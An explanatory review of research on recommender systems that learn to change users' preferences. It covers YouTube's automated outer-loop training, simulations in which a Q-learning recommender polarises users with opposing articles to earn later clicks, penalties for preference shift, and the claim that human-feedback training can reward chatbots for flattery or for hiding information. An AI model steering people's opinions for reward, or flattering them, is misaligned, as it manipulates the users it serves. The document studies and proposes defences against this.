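Platforms now use two-level training on live users. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at YouTube. In the inner loop, a ranking model learns to maximise a reward calculated from viewing sessions. In the outer loop, language models from Google's Gemini family propose changes to the training algorithm, the network and the reward itself. They then choose which versions to test on viewers and which to drop, partly using live metrics that take days or weeks to arrive. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final results. The system found a new reward that accounts for whether the user is actively engaging with the site, which raised an unnamed YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%.

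If each version keeps the same viewers throughout its test, a version that makes its viewers easier to engage will score better than one that doesn't, just as in the simulated news feed. But population-based training copies the learner's weights (the numbers it has learned), which gives the outer loop tight control over behaviour, while YouTube's outer loop selects only the design and trains each version afresh. YouTube's inner loop also already has a long-term incentive, so the outer loop adds to that incentive instead of revealing a hidden one. As with YouTube's earlier live tests, we can't tell from the results that Wang and colleagues report how much of any gain came from better recommendations and how much from changes in the viewers.

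The number of versions tested may matter too. Wang and colleagues estimate that the human workflow runs one to ten experiments a week and the automated one around a hundred. In the unit tests, larger populations produced more cooperation because they were more likely to contain an unusual learner for the outer loop to copy. Testing more versions could likewise raise the chance of finding one that does well by changing its viewers.

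Some companies automate less. *MLE Agents* (2026) describes a large search-ranking system in which language models run the offline experiments, while people set the objectives, review the final models and control the tests on users. People can therefore reject a version for reasons the metrics don't capture. But engineers who choose versions only by which gets the most engagement over a month are running an outer loop by hand.

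## A simulated recommender that learned to polarise its users

Krueger and colleagues trained their recommenders on immediate clicks, so the incentive to change readers had to come from the outer loop. A recommender that plans ahead can have this incentive without an outer loop, because its training already counts later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023, first version 2021) studied this simpler case in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their simulated recommender learned to show left-wing users right-wing articles, which those users rarely clicked. The articles strengthened those users' left-wing views, and they then clicked more left-wing articles.

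### From a recommendation to a later click

Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for other variables. In the simplest diagram of a recommender, the square is the choice of the next article, the circle is the record of what the user has seen and clicked, and the diamond is the reward for a new click.

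This diagram leaves out the user's opinions and interests. Suppose a site has recommended the same three articles about student politics to Alice and Bob, and both clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a circle at each step for the opinions and interests that the record does not reveal. An arrow runs to this circle from the previous recommendation, because what people read can change their interests. Another arrow runs from the circle to the next entry in the record.

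The larger diagram has two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

*recommendation → record → reward*

*recommendation → opinions → later record → later reward*

Designers want the system to use the first path, recommending something the user will click. On the second path, the system gets later clicks by changing the user. *Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the term "instrumental control incentive" for this. In a diagram, such an incentive can exist for any variable on a path from a decision to a reward.

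A path in the diagram shows only that the incentive is possible. A recommender has what Kasirzadeh and Evans call an instrumental goal only if it can change the user's opinions and doing so raises its expected reward. Both conditions depend on how people respond, which the diagram can't show. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) similarly argues that a system that hardly affects people probably has no incentive to change them, while one that can influence them easily often does.

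### Two definitions of user tampering

Under the first definition, user tampering is "learnable" for a recommender if it has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at any step. The second definition concerns the policy that training produced. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, for at least one state *s*,

*π(s) ≠ π′(s)*

Here π is the learned policy, and π′ is the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

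Engineers could use this definition as a test by training the system twice, once on users whose preferences respond to recommendations and once on users whose preferences don't, and comparing the two policies. In the ten-step example, the always-B policy fails the test because training would teach the system to show A if the user's chance of clicking B stayed at 0.4 whatever the system showed.

The test compares two recommenders rather than two groups of users, so it can show whether training exploited the fact that people's preferences can change, but not how much they did change. It also works only in simulation, because recommendations can influence the preferences of any real population.

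It also detects steering that isn't deliberate. The myopic system in the ten-step example switches to B after two chance showings because the user has come to like B more. With an unchanging user, the same system would have gone back to A. Because the two policies differ, the myopic system counts as exploiting user tampering, although it never sacrificed clicks to change the user's preferences. To identify deliberate steering, a researcher would also have to check whether the system makes recommendations that reduce clicks now and increase them only after the user has changed.

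### Thirty recommendations per user

In the simulation, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user and then starts again with another. Each article comes from one of three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. Each user has a hidden probability of clicking on articles from each source, and the recommender earns one point per click. Its state consists of six counts, the number of articles shown and the number clicked for each source. These counts have about 1.9 million possible combinations.

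Under the simulation's rule for changing opinions, when a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the user's probability of clicking left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, whether or not the user clicks. Seeing left-wing articles changes right-wing users' probability of clicking right-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the click probabilities at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for a user to click on everything from one side. They based the rule on research including a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

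The recommender learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps its estimates of future reward in a table. With a discount factor of 0.999, a click 29 steps ahead counts for 97% of an immediate one. Industrial systems more often use deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the tabular version because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might converge on a harmless policy even if tampering yielded more reward.

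The proof assumes that the state determines the probability of each outcome, which isn't quite true in this simulation. The counts omit the order of events, so a user who clicked four left-wing articles before seeing any right-wing ones has the same record as one who clicked them afterwards. A better reason to trust the result is that the team retrained the system several times and got nearly the same policy each time.

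They then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each of five users. With left-wing users, the learned policy went through three phases:

- In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it profiled the user by showing centrist and left-wing articles.
- In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing articles, despite the low chance of a click.
- In the second half, it mainly showed left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click.

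Right-wing users got the mirror image. The exception was the centrist user, who preferred the centrist source. The polarisation rule doesn't apply to this user, so recommendations couldn't change the user's preferences and the policy followed them. This is the closest the experiment comes to the second definition's comparison, since the same training produced no detour for a user whom recommendations could not affect.

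The three phases also appeared with four users who were not part of the training. One of them began with a 50% chance of clicking left-wing articles and a 5% chance for the other two sources. This is a fairly easy test, because the recommender's only information about users is their counts, and a new left-wing user soon produces counts like those of the left-wing users in training.

### How much depends on the polarisation rule

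The paper specifies only that the polarisation factor averages more than 1. The table assumes that it is always 1.1 and that the recommender already knows which user it is serving. The table compares showing the user's favourite source 30 times with the best plan that begins with opposing articles. The two right-wing users mirror the left-wing ones.

| User | Starting click probabilities (left / centre / right) | Expected clicks, favourite source only | Expected clicks, best plan |
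|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 12 | 18, after 7 opposing articles |
| Moderate left | 0.3 / 0.25 / 0.1 | 9 | 16, after 10 opposing articles |
| Centrist | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 12 | 12, with no opposing articles |

Showing the strong-left user a first right-wing article reduces expected clicks by 0.3 but adds 0.04 to the probability of a click on every later left-wing article. The gain exceeds the loss after eight more recommendations, which is why the recommender shows opposing articles early. With 30 recommendations, any factor above about 1.03 makes at least one opposing article worthwhile.

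The assumed rule therefore meant that polarising users earned more clicks over time, and the algorithm learned to do it. This is good evidence that a standard learning method, using only clicks and no built-in model of users' opinions, can learn to give up some clicks early on to shift those opinions and gain more later. It is not evidence that real users respond as the rule assumes. The research behind the rule concerned large volumes of opposing content, while the simulated users' opinions harden a little after every article. Those opinions also never drift back, and nothing outside the recommender affects them.

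The simulation's simplicity does make steering easier to recognise. In the Facebook model, a recommender strengthens people's preferences just by showing them what they already like, so planned and accidental drift look alike. In this simulation, articles from a user's own side don't change the user's opinions, so a policy that shows a run of articles the user dislikes is either still exploring or steering.

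Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a simple baseline that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then always picks the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned similar reward without exploiting tampering, and they find it worrying that training kept converging on tampering anyway.

However, the baseline polarises people too. Ten random articles include about three from the opposing side. With a factor of 1.1, those three raise the strong-left user's probability of clicking left-wing articles from 0.40 to about 0.55. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the baseline may make a handful of polarising recommendations by chance, but some of its reward probably comes from the resulting changes in opinion. Their second definition suggests a cleaner comparison, which is to retrain the system with the factor fixed at 1 and then test the resulting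 policy on users who do polarise. They don't report this experiment, or how far the users' click probabilities moved.

Q-learning optimises for even a slight gain in reward, so developers can't assume that a system won't tamper with its users just because the gain is small. But the small gap in reward means that a platform with users like these would lose little by choosing a policy that doesn't rely on polarising them.

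### When polarised users don't click more

Kasirzadeh and Evans recommend repeating the experiment with deep Q-learning, more sources and longer episodes. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), which was inspired by the 2021 version of their paper, had already done all three. Sparr's users have a position between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and the recommender chooses from seven categories of article over up to 500 steps. An article less than one point from the user's position pulls the user towards it, and one further away pushes the user away. Users who see too many articles they don't want may leave.

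Sparr tested five recommenders on the same 1,000 simulated users:

| Recommender | Share of recommendations clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Samples for 25 steps, then shows the most-clicked category | 61% | 20% |
| Deep Q-learning, rewarded for every click | 60% | 15% |
| Deep Q-learning, rewarded only for clicks on far-left or far-right articles | 59% | 18% |
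| Deep Q-learning, rewarded only for clicks on moderate articles | 51% | 23% |

The recommender rewarded for every click did not push users to the extremes. On average, it recommended no far-left or far-right articles, and it gathered users around −0.5 and 0.25, close to where the two largest groups had started. The recommender rewarded only for clicks on extreme articles moved most users to about −0.8 or 0.8. It first showed mildly partisan users articles that matched their views, and switched to extreme ones once it had built up their engagement.

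This result probably differs from the earlier one because the simulated users click differently. In Sparr's simulation, the probability of a click depends on the distance between the article and the user's position, so a moderate who sees moderate articles clicks as readily as an extremist who sees extreme ones. A system rewarded for all clicks therefore gains little by changing anyone's position. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, polarised users click more. Sparr also trained the click-rewarded recommender for 150,000 rounds and the two manipulative ones for a million, so it might have found a steering strategy with more training.

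In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a person with two possible sets of preferences, whom a system can switch irreversibly from the first to the second. They prove that if the changed person yields a higher average reward per step than the system could ever get without the change, then making the change is the best policy over a long enough horizon. In their example, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 the first time, because he dislikes them, and 100 each time after that, because he has come to believe them. The total reward is positive from the third step onwards.

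Shortening the horizon does not reliably solve the problem, however. It rules out strategies that take many steps and makes slow ones less worthwhile, but it also makes the system ignore the long-term harms of influence. Clickbait, for instance, gets clicks now but erodes users' trust in later recommendations, so a short-horizon system may choose it where a long-horizon one would not. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

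### Removing the reward that flows through opinions

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most existing fixes for reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward function, don't carry over to recommenders. The fixes require that the hidden quantity the system might tamper with has no effect on the state the system observes. A recommender's state consists of the user's clicks, which depend on the user's opinions, and the system couldn't learn what to recommend without those clicks.

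One idea does carry over in principle. *Agent Incentives* suggests rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, calculated from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user then earns nothing. The remedy that Farquhar and colleagues tried on the simulated news feed, which slowed readers' drift without stopping it, relies on the same idea. It is an example of their general method, path-specific objectives, which count only the reward that reaches the system along permitted paths in the diagram. Farquhar and colleagues call opinions "delicate" because it is hard to say which opinions a system should promote and easy to do harm by influencing them on purpose. The path through opinions is therefore not permitted:

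*score of a recommendation = expected clicks if opinions developed as they would have under a default recommendation*

For the strong-left user, with current opinions as the default, a right-wing article scores 0.1 and a left-wing one 0.4. The score excludes the extra left-wing clicks that a right-wing article would later produce, so the system shows left-wing articles throughout and gets 12 clicks instead of the 18 available from tampering.

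The method still allows a system to adapt to changes it did not seek. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is worth 1 point and the short one 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates each action as though the person will stay put, so it takes the long route. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short route. A recommender with such an objective would show more political content to someone who had become interested in politics independently.

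Kasirzadeh and Evans instead suggest combining several models that represent different groups, such as users and content creators. All of them except the user model would be trained with reinforcement learning. They think this would keep the benefits of planning ahead without letting the system learn to tamper with users. But a creator's future audience also depends on users' opinions, so a model that plans for creators could have the same incentive to tamper.

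### How opinions would have changed anyway

All these scores depend on predicting how the user's opinions would develop without the recommender's influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this an unsolved problem and raise it as an objection to the predicted-clicks proposal, which Farquhar and colleagues treat as a special case of their own method. If the model of the user never changes, someone who becomes interested in politics on their own will keep seeing little of it. If the model learns from the user's behaviour, it also learns from any changes that the recommender caused.

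A path-specific objective can start from the user's current opinions at each decision, which avoids relying on the outdated model. But then the system has to observe those opinions, and any shift the recommender caused by accident becomes the new starting point. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a trustworthy default policy. They acknowledge that, beyond a single step, experiments can measure the effects their objective needs only with further assumptions. The score combines the effects of a recommendation with opinions it has not changed, and no real user is ever in that situation.

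The diagrams may also be less reliable than they look. *Discovering Agents* (2022) considers where the user model in the predicted-clicks proposal comes from. If engineers build it from records of how users reacted to recommendations, then a change in how recommendations influence people will change the model, and therefore the policy. By this reasoning, the recommender adapts to its own influence on people, although the diagram shows no path through their opinions. If engineers build the model another way, the diagram may be correct.

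*Discovering Agents* concludes that this casts doubt on the method, and it lists the work of Kasirzadeh and Evans and that of Farquhar and colleagues among the affected applications. The problem is more serious for the remedy proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, because they rely on the absence of a path as a guarantee. Kasirzadeh and Evans use their diagram to show that a path exists, and their simulation confirms that a learner can use it.

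In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that such remedies treat welcome and unwelcome changes alike. One of the authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would presumably be glad if a recommender helped. They argue that a system can distinguish the two kinds of change only by learning people's preferences about their own preferences. It could, for example, ask users before showing them something likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. They concede that a recommender might then try to change the preferences on which people base their answers.

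Scoring by natural preferences can also backfire. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows the preferences he would have without its influence encourages him to write, so he becomes a poet and is miserable. Their 2024 paper compares eight objectives for systems that serve people whose preferences change. Each objective either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often favours doing nothing.

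*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how much a system influences people's preferences instead of removing its incentive to do so. The system would have a total budget for moving a person's preferences away from the baseline, and a maximum shift per step. Where researchers can't observe preferences, they could compare the choices people make in one fixed situation under each policy. Such a budget would have stopped the simulated recommender partway through its run of opposing articles, but enforcing one requires estimating natural preference shifts, the changes that would have occurred without the recommender.

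## Estimating preference shifts before a recommender is deployed

Testing a new recommender after launch can reveal shifts in users' preferences only once they have happened. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose predicting these shifts beforehand, using platforms' existing records of which recommendations users were shown and what they chose. A model trained on these records learns how users' preferences respond to what they see. Engineers then run the new recommender on users simulated with this model and measure how far their preferences end up from where they would otherwise have gone. If the gap is too large, the engineers retrain the recommender with a penalty for it.

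The Facebook team, Krueger and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Evans all wrote the rule for how their simulated users change. In this proposal, the researchers estimate that rule from data, and their main remaining assumption is about how people choose from a slate.

### From choices to hidden preferences

Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit, a standard choice formula in economics:

*P(x) = share(x) × e^(β × value(x)) / Σ share(y) × e^(β × value(y))*

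P(x) is the probability that the user picks an item of type x, share(x) is the fraction of the slate made up of that type, and the sum runs over everything on the slate. As in the Facebook model, an item's value is found by multiplying each of the user's numbers by the item's matching number and adding the results. β sets how closely choices follow preferences. When it is zero, the user picks at random from the slate, and when it is high, the user nearly always picks the item with the highest value.

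Suppose a user is equally likely to be a comedy fan or a drama fan, an item is worth 1 to a fan of its genre and 0 to anyone else, and β is 1. A comedy fan picks a comedy 73% of the time from a slate that is half comedy and half drama, and a drama fan does so 27% of the time. One comedy click on that slate therefore raises the probability that the user is a comedy fan from 50% to 73%. If the slate is nine-tenths comedy, a comedy fan picks a comedy 96% of the time and a drama fan does so 77% of the time, so the same click raises the probability to only 56%. The formula gives less weight to clicks that the slate made likely. Bae's drift scores cannot do this because they are computed from reviews alone.

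The model that applies this formula is a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. It takes in a user's slates and choices up to some step and outputs probabilities for the user's preferences at the next step. Logs don't record preferences, so these estimates can't be checked directly during training. Instead, the choice formula uses the estimated preferences to calculate the probability of each item in the next slate, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the item the user picked. The network can predict choices well only if its estimates account for how people's choices change after particular slates.

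Engineers can then simulate a user under a recommender that has never run:

1. The model estimates the user's next preferences from the logged history.
2. The new recommender selects a slate, using the same history.
3. The choice formula gives the probability of each item, and the program draws one at random in those proportions.
4. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history and goes back to the first step.

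Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of where the user's preferences would go.

The forecast starts from users as they are today. If the old recommender has already pushed them to an extreme, the forecast will miss that shift. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second procedure, which estimates what would have happened if the new recommender had served a user from the beginning. One network infers the user's initial preferences from their later choices, and another simulates forwards from there. The second procedure's predictions were somewhat worse than the first's, partly because the simulating network has only an estimate of the user's initial preferences and no other information about their state of mind.

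### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues do not try to define harmful shifts. They define a few that they trust, called safe shifts, and flag a recommender for closer inspection if it takes people far from them. They measure how far as follows:

*distance = Σ [value of xₜ under induced preferences − value of xₜ under safe preferences]*

Here xₜ is the item the user picks at step t under the new recommender, and the sum runs over all steps. In the slides for their paper, Carroll and colleagues show preferences ranging from dry journalism to sensationalised news. Suppose a recommender has moved a reader from the first to the second. A sensational story might be worth 0.9 to the reader now but −0.2 under the safe preferences, so picking it adds 1.1 to the distance.

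The first baseline for "safe" is the user's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call it very crude, since it treats every change as suspect and would favour a system that stops people from changing. The second is natural preference shifts. Ideally, these are the changes that would occur if a person could see and take in all existing content and had full control over their own development. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so the researchers use the preferences that the user would develop with a random recommender, which at least removes the influence of a system that selects content for a purpose.

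The penalty in training uses both baselines. Let E be total engagement, E₀ the value of the same items under initial preferences, and Eₙ their value under natural ones. Subtracting each distance with weights v and w gives:

*E − v(E − E₀) − w(E − Eₙ) = (1 − v − w)E + vE₀ + wEₙ*

If both weights are one third, this is a third of E + E₀ + Eₙ. Carroll and colleagues weight the three terms equally in training and use their sum as an overall score. To score well, a recommender has to pick items that suit the user as they are under its influence, as they were when they first arrived, and as they would have become on a random feed.

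### Simulated users on a circle

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so the researchers simulated the users as well. Each preference and each item is a point on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference. The value is 1 if the two match, 0 if they are 90 degrees apart and −1 if they are opposite. Users' preferences start near 130 degrees.

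How consistently users choose, measured by β, depends on where their preferences lie. β peaks at 1 at 80 degrees and at 4 at 270 degrees. When offered every kind of content in equal amounts, a user with a β of 1 picks items worth 0.45 on average, and a user with a β of 4 picks items worth 0.86. A recommender can therefore do better by moving people to 270 degrees, where they are easier to satisfy because they choose more predictably. The researchers built in this incentive deliberately and note that not every real setting will have it.

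They adapted the rule for changing preferences from a 2021 economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own tastes. In their model, users expect future slates to contain even more of whatever was most common in the last one. If a slate is 60% sport and 40% cooking, they expect 77% and 23%. They then tend to adopt preferences that would make the expected content more enjoyable, although their present preferences count nine times as much as the new ones in that choice. Slates change these users' preferences whatever they pick, whereas the SlateQ system at YouTube assumed that only a clicked video affects the user's next state.

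The researchers trained myopic and long-horizon recommenders, with and without the penalty, and averaged their results over 1,000 simulated runs:

| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
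| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and gathered users at one point on the circle. The myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly, while users on a random feed drifted towards the other peak. Subtracting the table's rows puts the long-horizon recommender 7.57 from initial preferences and 8.58 from natural ones, and the myopic recommender about 3.7 from both. Planning ahead roughly doubled the shift, and the items users ended up choosing under the long-horizon recommender had negative net value when judged by their initial preferences.

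The penalised long-horizon recommender has by far the highest sum, but it was trained to maximise that sum. Its score is good evidence that training can follow such a penalty, and weaker evidence that the penalty identifies the shifts people would object to. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it is 30% compared with the unpenalised long-horizon recommender and 8% compared with the myopic one. By comparison, engineers at platforms such as Kuaishou report half-percent gains in time spent as a success.

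As a side effect, the penalty also rewards a recommender for catering to tastes that users no longer have. For the penalised long-horizon recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21, or −0.93, although an ordinary distance cannot be negative. Its users were choosing items that would have pleased them more under their earlier preferences than under their current ones.

### Scoring with the learned model

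These results use the simulated users' true preferences. A real platform would have only the learned model, both to train the recommender and to score it. Carroll and colleagues also tested the learned model, using logs of 10,000 users over ten steps each. They trained it on 7,500 logs and checked it on the rest. It estimated users' next preferences nearly as well as an exact calculation that used the true rule for how users change.

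Its scores for whole policies were less accurate. The table compares the true and estimated sums for four long-horizon recommenders, two trained directly on the simulated users and two trained only on the learned model's imitation of them.

| Recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty, trained on the imitation | 3.36 | 7.17 |
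| Penalty, trained on the users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalty, trained on the imitation | 15.52 | 15.15 |

In the learned model's estimates, both penalised recommenders scored well above both unpenalised ones, which is probably the comparison that matters most to a platform. The estimates kept the order between penalised and unpenalised recommenders but swapped the two penalised ones, although the researchers say that the order of the policies stayed the same.

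The errors are also larger for the recommenders that changed users most, and they make those recommenders look better than they are. For the unpenalised recommender trained on the users, the learned model's estimated distance is 3.53 from natural preferences and 4.30 from initial preferences, while the true distances are 8.58 and 7.57. A platform with a fixed limit on how far it may shift people, like the budget in *Constructive Alignment*, could approve a recommender that shifts them twice as far as the limit allows. This recommender differs from the myopic one by 3.36, and its estimated sum is too high by 2.58, which is most of that difference. The researchers report no estimated sum for the myopic recommender, so it is unclear whether the learned model's estimates would distinguish the two.

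The logs probably explain part of the error. In half of them, the recommender chose at random among slates that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed a balanced slate 80% of the time and one of the concentrated slates otherwise. A recommender that steers people would show them similar content repeatedly, but runs of ten such slates would be extremely rare in either half, so the learned model had very little data for predicting how people respond to them.

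The random feed was much easier to predict. Although the logs contained no such policy, the model's forecast of natural shifts closely resembled the true result. But users in half the logs saw balanced slates about eight times in ten, and around 500 of the 10,000 users probably saw nothing else. Carroll and colleagues say they arranged this on purpose, to represent a platform whose past recommenders resemble the safe one. Few platforms are like that, because most logs come from personalised feeds. YouTube gave 5% of users partly random recommendations, but that was an experiment. On a platform with personalised feeds, the model would have to extrapolate to estimate the natural baseline too. The researchers hope that real logs will be varied enough, since they come from many different recommenders.

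### A random feed as the natural state

Even a perfect forecast of how preferences would change under a random feed would not show how they would change without an algorithm. In the simulation, the random feed shifted users' preferences from their starting point, because the rule for changing preferences responds to any slate. The simulated catalogue also holds equal amounts of every kind of content, whereas a real one depends on what creators have uploaded, often to suit the existing recommender.

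*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment that came close to using such a feed on a real platform. The control group kept the usual personalised recommendations. For the treatment group, the system replaced the preference weights it had learned for each user with random numbers. Treated users saw posts that were less popular than the control group's, rather than an average feed of more popular ones, because the random numbers did not resemble the preferences of actual users. According to the paper, the treatment should also change the feed least for people with average tastes and most for people with extreme ones. A shift measured against a random baseline would then partly reflect how unusual the person's tastes already were.

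In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to an "inaction policy", under which the system does nothing. This avoids treating a random feed as neutral, but it is unclear what doing nothing means for a video site, where every page has to show something. They concede that the policy is hard to specify in practice, and argue that designers should be more cautious about influencing people when it is especially hard to specify.

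### Noisy choices or changing tastes

The choice model affects how much drift the method finds. In the comedy and drama example, suppose someone picks a comedy from balanced slates on three days out of four, in no particular order. If β is about 1.1, a comedy fan whose taste never changes would choose this way. If β is 4, a comedy fan would pick a comedy 98% of the time, so the same choices would look like those of someone whose taste changes every few days.

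Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce identical choices. Their network can represent preferences only as a blend of four bell curves wrapped around the circle, and in their tests this restriction was enough to produce good estimates. They also gave the network a wrong formula for β. The estimates lost little accuracy, but larger errors in the formula made both the estimates and the predictions of choices worse. A platform could therefore compare several choice models by how well they predict held-out choices. This would rule out models that predict choices badly, but it can't distinguish between two models that predict the same choices from different preferences.

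People's choices also depend on what else is on the slate, in ways that the logit formula leaves out. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) simulate travellers who choose among three ways to travel. The travellers' favourite is fast and expensive, the second option is slow and cheap, and the third is a decoy that is slower than the second and costs more. When the favourite is listed first, it gets half of the clicks. When the two slow options are listed first, the decoy makes the cheap option look like a bargain, and the favourite's share falls to 24% while the overall click rate rises from 25.6% to 26.4%. Part of the fall comes from position, because travellers look at the third place only 60% of the time. When a middling option replaces the decoy, the same reordering leaves the click rate unchanged, so the gain in clicks came from the decoy.

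The travellers' preferences are the same in both cases. But in the logit formula, the ratio of clicks on two items depends only on their values and their shares of the slate, so a model built on it would show a change in preferences.

Netflix tested the choice model in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* by randomly assigning users to eight groups of about a million each for five weeks. In each group, the system gave one category, such as unscripted shows or films, extra places in the recommendations at the expense of other titles. Netflix could then compare the viewing that the extra places displaced with the model's predictions. This kind of experiment tests the formula that links slates to choices, which Carroll and colleagues have to assume, but it doesn't measure how tastes change.

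A more basic objection is that there may be no settled preference behind a choice. Carroll and colleagues mention this possibility themselves, citing Ariely and Norton (2008), who argue that actions create preferences as well as reveal them. Someone who picks a documentary on a whim may come to think of themselves as a person who likes documentaries. The learned model could partly account for this, since its input includes each user's past choices and it can learn that one documentary tends to lead to another. But then its "preferences" summarise what the person is likely to pick next, and the distance between induced and safe preferences compares two predictions of behaviour. Carroll and colleagues note that one could drop preferences and measure behaviour directly, but this would lose the structure that separates what people want from what the slate offered them.

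### Whose preferences should judge the change

Even if all these estimates were exact, a platform would still have to decide whether a shift was unwanted, and a person may judge the shift differently before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give each of a person's possible states of mind its own reward function, which can be used to evaluate any action the system takes. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all of these reward functions.

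Bob is such a case. He rates conspiracy theories at −100 when he is a sceptic and 100 when he is a believer, and he becomes a sceptic again if the system stops showing them. The table gives the total for showing him conspiracy theories ten times in a row, with doing nothing worth 0. The last row is the sum of the three terms of the 2022 score.

| Whose preferences judge each step | Bob starts as a sceptic | Bob starts as a believer |
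|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | 800 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he would have been if left alone | −1,000 | −800 |
| Sum of the three | −1,200 | 1,200 |

The first row counts engagement as long-horizon recommenders do, and it favours converting Bob. The 2022 score does not favour converting Bob the sceptic, because the two baselines outweigh his later enthusiasm. But if Bob starts as a believer, it favours showing him conspiracy theories for as long as the system runs, even though he would give them up if left alone. Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in and attribute it to judging by initial preferences. Periodic retraining may not solve it, because a believer who is asked again will say he wants to stay one.

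Many users arrive from other apps, so a platform's first record of someone seldom predates their use of recommenders. The backward-looking procedure in the 2022 paper can go back only to the first logged choice.

Judging by the person's final preferences is worse still. For Bob, it gives 1,000 points in both columns. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare finished answers. Carroll and colleagues argue that this comes close to judging by final preferences, and that it can reward a chatbot for flattering people or hiding information from them. A designer could instead pick one set of preferences as correct, but that requires a moral judgement that the mathematics can't supply. Carroll and colleagues note that the numbers could be the same if the example involved piano practice instead of conspiracy theories, yet many people would then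 want the system to persist through Bob's early dislike.

They also propose a rule that avoids choosing between selves. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person that could arise rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

*value of π to self θ ≥ value of doing nothing to self θ, for every possible θ*

The system chooses a passing policy that no other passing policy beats, where one policy beats another if it is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. The rule allows influence that every self would welcome. In Bob's case, only inaction passes, because the sceptic objects to the conspiracy theories and the beginner objects to the piano practice.

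Carroll and colleagues assume for this analysis that the system knows every self a user could become and how each arises. The difficulty remains even then, and they take this as evidence that it comes from preference change itself and would persist however well researchers could measure preferences. They point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of whose wishes count.

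### Models of real users

As of late 2026, no published study seems to have applied the 2022 method to a platform's real users. The closest work fits simulated users to real records.

Zhu and colleagues built one user model from a search engine's logs and took another from a benchmark based on logs from NetEase, a Chinese games company. Before a recommender starts, their program shows each simulated user every item on its own and records the probability of a click. This gives the user's initial favourites without influence from neighbouring items. The program repeats the test after later rounds and compares the new list of favourites with the first, giving more weight to the top places. The preference-shift score is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

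In the NetEase simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks had 55% of its recommendations clicked and a shift score of 0.77. A policy that always ranked items by the user's initial preferences had 44% clicked and a shift score of 0.65. Relative to that policy, the first recommender induced a shift of only about 0.12. Two ordinary sequential models fell in between. Letting them use people's latest clicks raised their click rates by two to three percentage points and lowered the share of clicks that went to original favourites, but raised the shift score by less than 0.01.

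These figures come from a test that trained the sequential models on logs from the click-maximising recommender. When the logs came mostly from the policy based on initial preferences, the versions that ignored recent clicks caused the larger shifts. The researchers conclude that a recommender tends to reproduce the steering in its training data. Their further conclusion that "real users can be manipulated" goes beyond their evidence, because the users in the test are neural networks trained to imitate players' clicks. Like the learned model of Carroll and colleagues, those networks must predict how people respond to sequences of recommendations that the logs rarely contain. The journal version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), urges researchers to optimise recommendations subject to a limit on how far a system may manipulate preferences.

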